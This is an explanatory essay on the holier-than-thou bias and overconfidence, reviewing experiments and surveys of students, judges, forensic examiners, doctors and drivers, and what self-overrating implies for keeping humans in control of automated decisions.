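# The Holier-Than-Thou Bias: Overrating One's Own Decisions Despite Evidence of Human Error

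## What the bias is and how it can be measured

The holier-than-thou bias is the tendency to overrate one's own decisions while accepting that other people often err. It is a form of self-enhancement, which in psychology means seeing oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants. The bias matters when people decide how much to leave to machines, because someone who overrates their own judgement may want people like themselves to keep making the final decisions.

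A judge might agree that irrelevant facts sway judges but believe that they do not sway her. She would be right about judges in general. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Cognitive and Social Biases in Judicial Decision-Making* (2021) describes an experiment in which American administrative law judges set the damages in a test case. The researchers told half of them that the plaintiff had seen a similar case on television, in which the judge awarded $415,300. The median award was $50,000 among these judges and $6,250 among the others, who heard nothing about television. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Debiasing Strategies and Judicial Decision-Making*, lists emotions, idiosyncrasies and preferences among the extraneous factors that affect the outcome of cases, and the law review article *Misjudging* notes that nobody would need appeal courts if there were no risk of judicial error.

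The second half of her view is harder to assess. When the same researchers asked administrative law judges to rank themselves against colleagues on avoiding bias, 97.2% placed themselves in the top half. They cannot all be right, but the ranking does not show which ones are wrong, and the judge cannot find out by looking inward. She decides each case once, so she never sees the award she would have made without the television figure. She may be right about herself on some questions. The Australian Law Reform Commission also reports a study in which American judges ruling on warrants ignored inadmissible proof that the defendant had a weapon, although it treats that result as an exception.

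### From good conduct to good decisions

Psychologists first applied the phrase "holier than thou" to selfless, kind and generous behaviour, a narrower subject than the quality of a judge's rulings. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) reports that people typically think they are more likely than their peers to behave in these ways. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes the usual questions, which ask people whether they and their peers will give to charity, cooperate with a stranger in an experiment, or vote in the coming election. In this strict sense, the holier-than-thou effect is the finding that people predict more socially desirable behaviour from themselves than from their peers, and more than they then show. Measuring it requires a count of what people actually do, because a gap between their predictions for themselves and for others could mean either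 that they flatter themselves or that they are too cynical about everybody else. Epley and Dunning's experiments included such counts.

Applying the term to professional decisions needs evidence of its own, partly because the explanation may not carry over. Dunning argues that people see how circumstances constrain others but look mainly at their intentions when judging themselves, which he calls misguided exceptionalism. This fits charitable giving well, since giving is largely a matter of will, but it fits reading an X-ray less well because a radiologist can intend to find a tumour and still miss it.

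Professional decisions are also harder to score than whether a student voted, which anyone can check. To check a diagnosis or a conviction, researchers need a reference standard, meaning an independent finding, such as an autopsy or a DNA test, against which a decision counts as right or wrong. Many decisions, such as the proper length of a prison sentence, have no such standard. There is also some reason to think professionals differ from students predicting their own generosity. Australian courts have traditionally credited judges with a better than ordinary ability to put irrelevant matter aside, because of their "training, tradition and oath". That may be too generous, but researchers cannot refute it with data on daffodil sales for charity. Extending the bias to professionals is plausible because Dunning's laboratory has found false beliefs about competence as well as about character.

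### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence" can refer to three different errors. Moore and Healy distinguished them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), using examples from a ten-question quiz.

- Overestimation is thinking that one's performance is better than it is, measured against the actual result. A student believes he got five answers right and got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among others than one's performance warrants. A student guesses that hers is the best score in the class when half the class did better.
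- Overprecision is being more certain that one's answer is right than one's record justifies. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above it.

Moore and Healy showed that these do not always go together. They gave 82 participants 18 quizzes each, a mix of easy, medium and hard, and paid them for accurate guesses. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. In the table, overplacement is the lead participants believed they had over that other person, minus their actual lead.

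| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the easy quizzes, people slightly underestimated their own scores but overestimated how much better they had done than others. On the hard quizzes, they overestimated their own scores but also overestimated how much worse they had done than others. Across the 18 quizzes, the error in people's estimates of their own scores and the error in their comparisons with others had a correlation of −0.64.

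Moore and Healy's explanation does not require vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, and where information is poor they lean on what they expected beforehand. In simplified form:

estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × evidence from taking the quiz

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is weaker, so it is larger for other people than for oneself. Suppose a student expects everybody to score 5, and gives that expectation a weight of one quarter when judging herself and one half when judging others. If the quiz is easy and everybody scores 9, she will put herself at 8 and the others at 7, underestimating her score and overplacing herself. If the quiz is hard and everybody scores 1, she will put herself at 2 and the others at 3, overestimating her score and underplacing herself.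 Moore and Healy's account needs only that estimates move part of the way from the old expectation towards the new evidence, and they do not claim that people reason like statisticians.

Overprecision was more persistent. Participants were, on average, 90.5% confident that their ranges contained the true score, but the ranges did so only 73.1% of the time. Confidence exceeded accuracy on easy, medium and hard quizzes. The ranges were more accurate when participants had more information, containing the true score 55.1% of the time before a quiz and 85.6% after it. The theory that accounts for the other two errors does little to explain why overprecision persists.

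This limits what a survey of professionals can prove. If nearly every judge claims to be better than the median judge, some of them must be overplacing themselves. That does not show that they overestimate how often they are right, and they may even underestimate it if the work feels routine. Researchers also cannot measure overconfidence on a convenient task and assume the result holds in a courtroom or an operating theatre. Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence in forecasting baseball, solving pattern puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable from task to task. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how researchers elicit it.

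### Related measures

The better-than-average effect occurs when most people in a group rate themselves above the group's average or median. Most of them can be right about the average. If nine of ten clerks make no mistakes in a month and the tenth makes ten, the average is one mistake, and nine clerks are better than average. Careful surveys therefore ask people whether they belong in the top half, because most of a group cannot be better than its median.

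The bias blind spot is seeing a bias in others' judgement while denying it in one's own. Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of doctors who accept gifts from drug companies. Most agree that gifts unconsciously influence what other doctors prescribe, but believe their own prescriptions are unaffected. In a standard questionnaire from *Bias blind spot*, people read descriptions of 14 biases and rate, from 1 to 7, how much each applies to them and to the average American. Someone who answers 3 for themselves and 5 for the average American scores 2 on that item, and their average score across all the items measures their blind spot.

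This score does not measure how biased a person actually is, so someone who really is less biased than most would get a high score by answering honestly. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, along with the rival idea that people rely too much on introspection when they assess themselves. One argument against the idea that high scorers really are less biased is that intelligence seems to offer no protection, since the Australian Law Reform Commission cites research in which it did not limit the effect.

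Courts can avoid the problem by using a test that does not depend on what the judge thinks of herself. In Australia, a judge accused of bias normally decides whether to step aside, which the Commission thinks is likely to lead to error. But the legal test is whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear bias. In *Webb v GetSwift Limited (No 6)*, Lee (2020) declined to give up a class action after hearing a regulator's case on largely the same facts, while accepting that his confidence in keeping an open mind was irrelevant. On appeal, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia held in *GetSwift Limited v Webb* (2021) that he should have stepped aside, citing "human frailty" and the subconscious effect that outside information might have. The case shows that the rule can work without anyone diagnosing the holier-than-thou bias, but it is not an example of that bias, because the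 judges did not find that he was biased.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, 80% of the judgements they hold with 80% confidence are right. In *Why write judgments* (2014), Gageler, a judge of the High Court of Australia, recalls that as a practising lawyer he used to offer clients an answer with 90% confidence for a day's thought, or 95% for a week's. He later concluded that he had been treating his confidence as the probability of being right, and that the true figures were almost certainly lower. He suggested 80% and 90%, but these are illustrative numbers chosen to suit a calculation elsewhere in his article. To measure his calibration, somebody would have to go back through his old opinions and count how many were correct.

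### From self-rating to human control

Four more terms apply when a machine is involved in a decision. An automated decision has a human in the loop if a person must approve it, or can change it, before it takes effect. An override occurs when a human reviewer replaces the machine's decision with their own. People show algorithm aversion when they prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well. They show automation bias when they accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The same person can show both, for instance by arguing for human review in general and then approving the machine's outputs without checking them.

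The argument linking the holier-than-thou bias to human control depends on four connected claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. People overrate their own decisions. To establish this, researchers need people's ratings of themselves and the results of the decisions they rated.
2. Human errors are frequent and serious. This takes counts of error against a reference standard. It could be true of people who are perfectly modest.
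3. Overrating makes people want human control. Here researchers have to show that the preference depends on the self-rating, because people might also want a human in charge so that somebody can be held responsible, or because they distrust machines.
4. Human control improves results, or worsens them. Only a comparison of the machine's decisions with and without the human can settle which.

A calculation in Gageler's article shows that if three judges are each right 80% of the time, and decide independently by majority vote, the court will be right about 90% of the time. But a judge who simply agrees with a colleague adds nothing to the court's accuracy, because they repeat the colleague's errors. Likewise, a reviewer who approves everything a program recommends does not make its decisions more accurate. How useful a human reviewer is therefore depends on whether they use their own judgement,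 as well as on how good that judgement is.

Even if people favour human control partly because they overrate human decisions, above all their own, this bias does not justify human control. Suppose a judge is right in 80% of bail decisions but believes she is right in 90%. If she is offered a program that is right in 85%, she will prefer her own judgement, and more of the decisions will be wrong as a result. If the program is right in only 75%, she will still prefer her own judgement, and her decisions will be more accurate than the program's. Her bias leads to the same preference in both cases, but whether that preference improves accuracy depends on how well the program performs, not on her opinion of herself.

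Showing that a preference for human control came from self-flattery removes one reason for the preference but does not show that it is mistaken. Someone may believe that a person should be accountable for a decision to imprison a defendant, or should hear the defendant out first, without believing that people make such decisions especially well.

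## Experiments that compare what people predict with what they do

*I Eat Healthier Than You*, a study of food choices, points out that when people expect to behave better than others, the gap alone does not show whether they are wrong about themselves, about others, or both. To find out, researchers ask people to predict what they and their peers would do in a situation, then put people in that situation and see which prediction was closer to what they did.

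### Daffodils, votes and small sums of money

Epley and Dunning used this design at Cornell University. According to Dye (2010), in *Science Behind 'Holier-Than-Thou'*, a month before a campus charity drive, Epley asked about 250 students in a classroom whether they would buy a daffodil to support the American Cancer Society. A couple of days after the drive, the researchers returned to the classroom and asked who had bought one. Because the students reported their own purchases, any who lied to look generous would have made the group's overestimate of itself look smaller than it was.

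Other experiments used money. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other. Betrayal pays each player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Epley and Dunning compared students' forecasts with the choices students made when they actually played. *The Faults of Others* (Haidt, 2006) describes another experiment in which researchers paid students $5 for taking part and asked how much of it they and others would give in response to a charitable appeal. The researchers then reran the study with a real request.

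In the voting study, each student instead judged one other student, after learning a few facts such as how interested that person was in the election.

| Behaviour | Forecast for self | Forecast for peers | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a charity daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Average gift from a $5 fee | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

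In every row, the students' forecast for their peers was much closer to the truth than their forecast for themselves. Both forecasts were too favorable, but the one for peers only slightly.

The voting figures are the least certain. Dunning attributes both the voting and the Prisoner's Dilemma results to the second study of the 2000 paper, but Haidt describes that paper's experiments in order, with the Prisoner's Dilemma second and no mention of voting. An article in The Psychologist credits the flower, voting and cooperation findings jointly to the 2000 paper and a 2006 paper by the same pair, so the voting study may well come from the later one. Dye gives different numbers for a voting experiment: 84% predicted for oneself, 67% predicted for peers and 68% observed.

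Not all larger studies of voters find that people overrate themselves. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* compares the answers of 29,403 people, in seven surveys before three elections, with records of who voted. Many people who said they would vote did not, but many who said they would not vote did, and these errors largely offset each other. By contrast, *Predicting whether you are going to vote* (Bownds, 2016) reproduces the abstract of two field studies in which most people who said they would vote did not.

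Even if people's forecasts for themselves are too high on average, they might still know themselves better than others do. The students who say they will vote could be the most likely to turn up. Dunning's laboratory tested this by correlating forecasts with behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People's forecasts of their own voting correlated with whether they voted at 0.51, and forecasts by peers who had five pieces of information about them correlated at 0.48. In the field studies that Bownds describes, campaign callers could also identify some of the people who would not keep their word. Among people who said they would vote, those whom callers rated "100% likely" to do so were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely.

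### Knowing the facts and not applying them

The experiment closest to the wider holier-than-thou bias used the $5 fee again. Epley and Dunning described the donation study to new students, who predicted that they would give much more than others. The researchers then revealed the actual donations one by one. The students used this evidence to lower their estimates of what other people would give, but did not change their estimates of what they would give themselves.

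This could be reasonable for a single student, who may know that she is unusually generous, but not for the group, because most of a group of similar students cannot be unusual in the same direction. In Moore and Healy's model of quiz scores, people also rely less on general expectations when they judge themselves, because they have better information about themselves. But much of the extra information these students had was about what they intended to do, and they had not yet had to do it.

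In what Dunning calls misguided exceptionalism, people judge themselves by their intentions and others by their circumstances. They also rely more on past conduct when predicting what others will do than when predicting what they will do themselves. Students forecasting their own exam results give too much weight to the mark they are aiming for, but they forecast other students' results from past marks, which is more accurate.

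Emily Balcetis and Dunning tested the part of this explanation that concerns situations. They told students about an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and asked how likely the students and others would be to help. Bystanders generally help less when other people are present, because each takes the others' inaction as a cue. The students foresaw this for their peers, expecting 72% to help when alone and 50% in a group of three. They put their own chance of helping at about 90% in both situations. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people who were alone helped, and 23% of people in groups did.

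The students judged the group's effect on others fairly well, expecting a fall of 22 percentage points when the real one was 27. But they overestimated how helpful others would be, by 22 points for people alone and 27 for people in groups, which qualifies the claim that people are accurate about their peers. They also denied that the group would affect them at all. A judge makes the same kind of claim when she agrees that a figure from television influences other judges' awards but not her own.

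Jarrett (2012), in *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own*, reports two more experiments from the same paper. Students put in a bad mood by a boring video gave 23% less to charity, and students who marked their own quiz anonymously cheated more. Those making predictions underestimated both effects in their peers, but still expected them, while expecting neither in themselves.

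This kind of exemption can lead people to turn down help. Dunning describes a study by Koehler and colleagues in which participants considered a service that offered savings tips and monitored their spending. They thought it would have almost no effect on whether they kept to their own budget, but would make other people 17% more likely to keep to theirs. People randomly assigned to the service improved by about 11%.

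### Individualist and collectivist cultures

If people overrate themselves because they put too much weight on their own will, the error should be smaller among people who think of themselves more in terms of duties and relationships. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) tested this in four studies. Participants from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would share a reward, how much they would donate and how reliably they would avoid being rude. Participants from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate about themselves. Both groups were roughly right about how their peers would behave.

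In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later they had the chance to give them. Children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave, on average, as many as they had predicted.

British and Spanish children differ in more than their ideas about the self, so other differences could explain the result. In the fourth study, Balcetis and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing individualists and collectivists from the same cultural group, and the collectivists were still more accurate. The results suggest that the size of the error among Cornell students does not reliably predict its size elsewhere.

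### When people behave better than they forecast

In some experiments, people behave better than they predicted. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould studied cheating on a maths test in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*. PsyPost's *Are we more or less moral than we think?* (2011) describes the experiment. Students faced 15 questions and would earn $5 for ten or more right answers. The researchers told one group that a software fault made the answer appear if they pressed the space bar, and that nobody else would know. A second group read about this temptation and predicted, for each question, whether they would cheat. A third group took the test with no chance to cheat.

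The students who could cheat did so significantly less than the second group had predicted for themselves. They also showed more signs of arousal in their heart activity and sweating, which statistically accounted for the gap. The researchers concluded that people who only imagine a temptation do not feel the nervousness that would hold them back. Teper acknowledged that other work had found the opposite pattern and thought that a larger reward, such as $100, might reverse this result.

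This error, which researchers call the moral forecasting error, also appeared in a stricter test. Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad repeated the experiment in a preregistered online study with samples from the general population. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, reports that forecast cheating exceeded actual cheating by 0.69 standard deviations among 1,839 Canadians and 0.72 among 1,381 Americans, both large differences. A debiasing intervention designed to correct the forecasts had practically no effect (d = 0.01).

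The error did not appear when Bø and Sjåstad measured dishonesty another way, with a "mind game" in which people make a choice in their heads and then report whether it won, so nobody can catch an individual lying. Forecasts and behaviour hardly differed in this task (φ = 0.03, where 0 means no association). People may be too pessimistic about their honesty only when cheating takes a visible act such as pressing a key, but two tasks are too few to establish that.

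Participants in both experiments also predicted that other people would cheat much more than they would themselves. On the maths task, people cheated less than they had predicted they would, so their predictions for others must have been even further from the truth. Like the Cornell students, they felt superior to their peers, but their larger mistake was being too cynical about others. Epley and Dunning's conclusion that people are more wrong about themselves than about others therefore holds for giving, helping and cooperating, but not for at least one kind of cheating.

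*Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) also found undue cynicism when it replicated two older studies with about 800 Americans and 800 Britons. Participants overestimated how much payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood, and how much smokers and non-smokers would disagree about smoking rules. But the paper compared these estimates with what people said they intended or preferred, and the daffodil study shows how much people's actions can differ from their intentions.

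Dunning and Detlef Fetchenhauer found that people underestimate how trustworthy others are. According to Tappin and McKay's summary in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, their explanation is that experience corrects too much trust more often than too little. Someone who trusts a stranger sometimes learns that it was a mistake, but someone who refuses never learns that the stranger would have been honest.

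Predictions also depend on whether researchers ask about a group or an individual. PsyPost's *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals* describes experiments in which participants expected a randomly chosen member of a group to behave more morally than the group itself, and expected themselves to behave better than either. Someone who says that humans decide badly is judging a group, so some of the gap between that opinion and their opinion of themselves may come from comparing a group with an individual. They might judge a named colleague less harshly. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because students in the voting study judged individuals and their forecasts were still 23 points lower than the ones people made for themselves.

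### Less evil rather than holier

Epley later narrowed the original claim. In *Maybe holier, but definitely less evil, than you* (2016), he and Nadav Klein argued that research on self-righteousness had failed to distinguish between believing that one is more moral than other people and believing that one is less immoral. They found the second belief more reliably than the first.

Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes one of the follow-up experiments, in which an "actor" split $10 with another participant. The researchers told some actors to keep $9 and others to keep $1, then asked everyone whether the actors would have done the same if free to choose. Actors who had kept $9 were less likely than their partners to think the split reflected the actor's character, but actors who had kept $1 were no more likely than their partners to think so. In related experiments, people believed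 that they would feel worse than others would after doing something unethical, and that they were less capable than others of extreme misconduct.

Because the researchers dictated the split, nobody can tell whether the actors or their partners were right, so these experiments do not show an error as the daffodil study does. They do suggest how people might exempt themselves at work. A doctor need not think herself brilliant to believe that she would not have missed the tumour that a colleague missed. Klein and Epley did not test whether professionals think this way.

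Much of the evidence on self-exemption comes from a few overlapping teams, and there is little independent replication. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published findings, has no entry for the 2008 culture studies or for Klein and Epley's 2016 paper. There also seems to be no direct replication of the 2000 experiments to compare with Bø and Sjåstad's work on cheating.

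### From conduct to skill

Almost all of these experiments concern conduct people can choose, so they do not test whether people overrate skills such as reading X-rays. People may well overrate their skills less than their conduct. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* reviews research in which people flattered themselves more about moral qualities such as honesty than about competence. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) likewise found a larger effect for personality traits than for abilities.

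Feeling superior may also be a poor predictor of how a person acts. Tappin and McKay had about 1,240 people rate themselves and the average person on traits such as honesty and fairness. The participants also played games in which they could share small sums with a stranger or repay a stranger's trust. People who felt more superior were no more or less fair, trusting or trustworthy than the rest. If the same were true of skill, a professional's high opinion of her own judgement would be no reason to trust or distrust it.

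A test of skill with the same design as the daffodil study produced a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), participants predicted on average that they would answer 13.94 of 20 questions correctly and that the group would average nearly one fewer. The actual average was 12.84, so their forecast for the group was about right, but their forecast for themselves was about one question too high. Individual results varied, with 55.5% overestimating their own score and 33.5% underestimating it.

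These participants also voted on whether the test or a lottery should determine their reward. Of the 174 who expected to beat the group's average, 152 voted for the test, compared with only 40 of the 98 who did not expect to beat it. This suggests that those who predicted an above-average score believed their forecasts and were not just trying to sound good. However, choosing between one's own skill and a lottery is easier than choosing between one's own skill and a competent machine.

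Dunning cites research on trainee surgeons, which is the closest these studies come to examining a profession. Ratings by supervisors and fellow trainees predicted the trainees' results in their final surgical exams better than the trainees' self-ratings did. This is evidence that colleagues can see something about a surgeon's ability that she cannot. It does not show that the trainees overrated themselves, because self-ratings can also predict poorly when some people rate themselves too low and others too high.

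## Surveys in which professionals rank themselves

Surveys of professionals are closer to the wider holier-than-thou bias than the daffodil experiment is, because respondents rate skills they use at work. Researchers usually ask them to rank themselves against their colleagues, and most place themselves near the top. Unlike Epley and Dunning, the researchers do not then watch the same people make decisions, so they have to infer error from the rankings alone, which is difficult.

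### Judges

*Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reports how 36 administrative law judges at a conference in New York City in the summer of 2008 ranked their own ability to avoid racial bias. Thirty-five put themselves in the top half, and 18 put themselves in the top quarter, where only nine belong if the 36 are compared with each other. The judges also ranked themselves on assessing witnesses' credibility and helping parties to settle.

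In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) had earlier studied 167 US federal magistrate judges, who assist federal trial judges. They reminded the judges that appeal courts rarely overturn their decisions, then asked each to rank their own reversal rate among those of the judges in the room. *Misjudging* gives the results for the 155 who answered.

| Judges and skill | Best quarter | Second quarter | Lower half |
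|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative law judges: avoiding racial bias | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Administrative law judges: assessing credibility | 25% | 58% | 17% |
| Administrative law judges: helping parties settle | 31% | 56% | 14% |
| Magistrate judges: low reversal rate | 56.1% | 31.6% | 12.3% |

A quarter of the judges placed themselves in the top quarter for assessing credibility, which is the right proportion. Too many placed themselves in the second quarter, so most judges thought they were fairly good at it rather than outstanding. They rated themselves much more highly at avoiding racial bias. This fits the finding that people flatter themselves more about moral qualities than about competence, but the judges may also have had less evidence about their own bias. A judge can see whether a case settles, and sometimes learns later that a witness lied, but she seldom finds out whether a party's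 race affected her ruling.

The New York judges also took a three-question test of whether people check their first impressions. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the right answer is five. Judges who scored higher on the test ranked themselves lower on avoiding bias. This result only just reached statistical significance in a small group, and it does not show that the more modest judges were less biased.

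Another approach is to ask the people who appear before the judges. *Differing Perceptions of Attorney Fees in Bankruptcy Cases* (Eisenberg, 1994) compared bankruptcy judges' and lawyers' accounts of how quickly judges rule on lawyers' fee requests. Among the judges, 77.6% said they decided interim requests at the hearing, but only 45.5% of the lawyers said judges in their district did so. For final requests, the figures were 71.3% and 42.5%.

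The judges and lawyers cannot both be right unless they had different courts in mind. The dates in the court files would have shown which group was right. The lawyers may have been wrong, since people waiting for their money may remember the slow rulings best. Eisenberg also found that the lawyers rated their own professional performance higher than the judges did.

### Forensic examiners and doctors

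Some surveys ask professionals whether bias affects them, rather than asking them to rank themselves. For *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017), Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. About seven in ten agreed that cognitive bias is a cause for concern in forensic science. About half said the same of their own specialty, and only about a quarter thought bias influenced their own judgements. Many also believed that examiners can reduce bias by willpower, a claim that psychologists who study unconscious influences doubt.

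In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Mental Health Assessment* (2018), Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues put similar questions to 1,099 psychologists and other mental health professionals who assess people for the courts. About four in five saw bias as a concern in such assessments, but about half saw it as a concern in their own. More experienced professionals were less likely to be concerned about their own judgements. They may have learned to avoid bias or merely grown used to trusting themselves, and the survey could not show which.

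Trainee doctors answered similarly about gifts and other promotions from drug companies. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee surveyed 105 of them for *Of Principles and Pens* (2001). While 61% said promotions did not influence their own prescribing, only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected.

These answers do not necessarily contradict each other. If bias influences a quarter of forensic examiners, that is a good reason for concern about forensic science, and the other three quarters are right to say that it does not influence them. An examiner who worries about the field but not about herself contradicts herself only if she also thinks that the typical examiner is biased and that she is typical.

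The doctors' answers are harder to reconcile, because so few of them thought their colleagues were immune. If 61% really were immune, most of the group underrated other doctors, but if only 16% were, many overrated themselves. The survey can't show which is true, for the same reason that the gap between students' forecasts for themselves and for their peers couldn't. Answering that would require prescribing records from before and after the gifts.

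### Drivers and everybody else

People in general, not only professionals, tend to rank themselves highly. Zell and colleagues combined 124 published articles, covering 291 samples and more than 950,000 people, and found a large better-than-average effect with little sign of publication bias. They report an effect size of 0.78, which means that the average difference between people's ratings of themselves and of an average peer was 0.78 times the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above average.

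The effect was larger when researchers asked people to compare themselves with others directly than when they asked them to rate themselves and the average person separately. It was also larger among European Americans than among East Asians. Zell and colleagues consider percentile ratings, which ask people what share of a group they equal or beat, the clearest evidence because they compare people with the median rather than the average.

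In the best-known percentile study, from 1981, Ola Svenson asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to rank either their safety or their skill as drivers against the other participants. Among the Americans, 88% thought they were safer than the median driver and 93% thought they were more skilled. The Swedish figures were 77% and 69%.

Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans. On a scale like Svenson's, 93% rated themselves safer than the median driver in their state, and 91% rated themselves more skilled.

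Svenson's scale had no option for people who thought they were exactly average. When Koppel and colleagues added one, the share claiming above-average skill fell from 91% to 78%, mostly because 14.6% chose the new option. Some of the 91% probably had no strong view and chose the flattering side because they had to pick one. Even with the new option, only about 7% rated themselves below average.

### How a careful person can rank herself too high

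Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that people who rank themselves like this are not necessarily deluded. They accept that most people cannot be better than the median, but this does not imply, as they are quoted in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, that "most people cannot rationally rate themselves above the median". People do not know exactly how good they are, so they have to judge from the evidence they have, and that evidence can lead most of them to place themselves above the median.

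A simplified version of their example has three equally large groups of drivers: poor, middling and good. Over some period, a poor driver has a 40% chance of avoiding an accident, a middling driver 45% and a good driver 95%. Drivers know these figures but not which group they belong to. Their only evidence about themselves is whether they have had an accident.

| Group | Share of all drivers | Chance of a clean record | Share of drivers with clean records |
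|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | 40% | 22% |
| Middling | 33% | 45% | 25% |
| Good | 33% | 95% | 53% |

The share of all drivers with a clean record is (0.40 + 0.45 + 0.95) / 3, or 60%. Of these, 0.95 / (0.40 + 0.45 + 0.95), or 53%, are good drivers. So each driver with a clean record should think she is slightly more likely than not to be in the top third. If asked whether she is, the sensible answer is yes, so 60% of drivers will say they are in the top third.

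Nearly half of those drivers are wrong, but they have reasoned no worse than someone who bets on a 53% chance and loses. Drivers who have had an accident should give themselves only a 4% chance of being in the top third. Averaged over all drivers, these chances come to 33%, the share who belong there.

This works because accidents are less common than clean records and are much stronger evidence of a person's skill level. Reversals on appeal may be similar. If appeal courts rarely overturn magistrate judges, most of those judges have seen only weak evidence that they are good at their job.

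### How many people can claim to be near the top

There is a limit to how far this argument can stretch. Suppose that people say they are in the top fraction *q* of a group only when they are at least 50% sure of it. Suppose also that their beliefs are right on average, so that the chances they give themselves of being in that fraction average out at *q*. If a share *x* of the group makes the claim, those people alone contribute at least 0.5*x* to the average, and everybody else contributes zero or more. Therefore:

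0.5*x* ≤ *q*, so *x* ≤ 2*q*

At most 40% of people can reasonably claim to be in the top fifth, and at most 50% can claim to be in the top quarter. Everyone can reasonably claim to be in the top half, so even if all respondents say they are above the median, this does not prove that anybody reasoned badly. In the example with three groups of drivers, 60% claim to be in the top third, just below the limit of 67%.

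In the table, this limit applies to the judges, the drivers and university teachers. Zell and colleagues mention a 1977 survey by K. Patricia Cross in which 94% of the faculty at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers and 68% put themselves in the top quarter.

| Group and claim | Share making the claim | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative law judges: top half at avoiding racial bias | 97% | 100% |
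| Administrative law judges: top quarter at avoiding racial bias | 50% | 50% |
| Magistrate judges: lower half of reversal rates | 87.7% | 100% |
| Magistrate judges: lowest quarter of reversal rates | 56.1% | 50% |
| Nebraska faculty: top quarter at teaching | 68% | 50% |
| Svenson's American drivers: safest fifth | about 50% | 40% |
| Koppel and colleagues' drivers: safest fifth | 46.5% | 40% |
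| Koppel and colleagues' drivers: most skilled fifth | 34.5% | 40% |

The share of administrative law judges who placed themselves in the top half, 97%, did not exceed the limit. This is the figure people are most likely to quote, but it is the weaker evidence of the two. Of the 35 judges who claimed the top half, at most 18, or 51%, could be right. The group was not overconfident if each of them was about 51% sure, but it was badly overconfident if they were 70% or 90% sure. The researchers did not ask how sure the judges were, so the survey cannot show whether they were overconfident.

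The judges' claim to be in the top quarter is harder to defend. It could be reasonable, but only if the 18 judges who made it were each exactly 50% sure of being there and the other 18 thought they had no chance. Few real groups could hold such beliefs, and the judges would also need evidence good enough to divide them into these two groups.

Suppose a judge's only evidence is that nobody has ever complained of racial bias in her rulings, which is true of 95% of judges. Even if every judge in the top quarter has such a record, it raises her chance of being in the top quarter from 25% to only 26% (25 / 95). The same record could raise her chance of being in the top half from 50% to 53%. If being at least 50% sure is enough to claim a rank, the record could justify nearly every judge who claims the top half, but none who claims the top quarter.

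About 87 of the 155 magistrate judges placed themselves in the lowest quarter of reversal rates, more than the 77 or 78 the limit allows. Even if every judge reasoned perfectly, chance alone could produce an excess that large about 7% of the time in a group of this size. A more serious difficulty is that judges can tie. If 87 of them had never been overturned, they all shared the lowest possible rate and had good reason to tick the lowest quarter. The researchers did not compare the judges' self-reports with their actual records.

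The drivers in the replication exceeded the limit for safety but not for skill. The excess is too large to be chance, but the limit applies only if the people answering are typical of the group they compare themselves with, and these drivers compared themselves with all drivers in their state, not with each other. If just 24% of them really were among the safest fifth of drivers in their state, the limit would rise to 48% and their answers would fall within it. Their average age was 40, so they may well have included a smaller share of reckless teenagers than the state's drivers as a whole. Svenson's Americans compared themselves with each other, which avoids this problem, but only about half of the 81 answered the question on safety.

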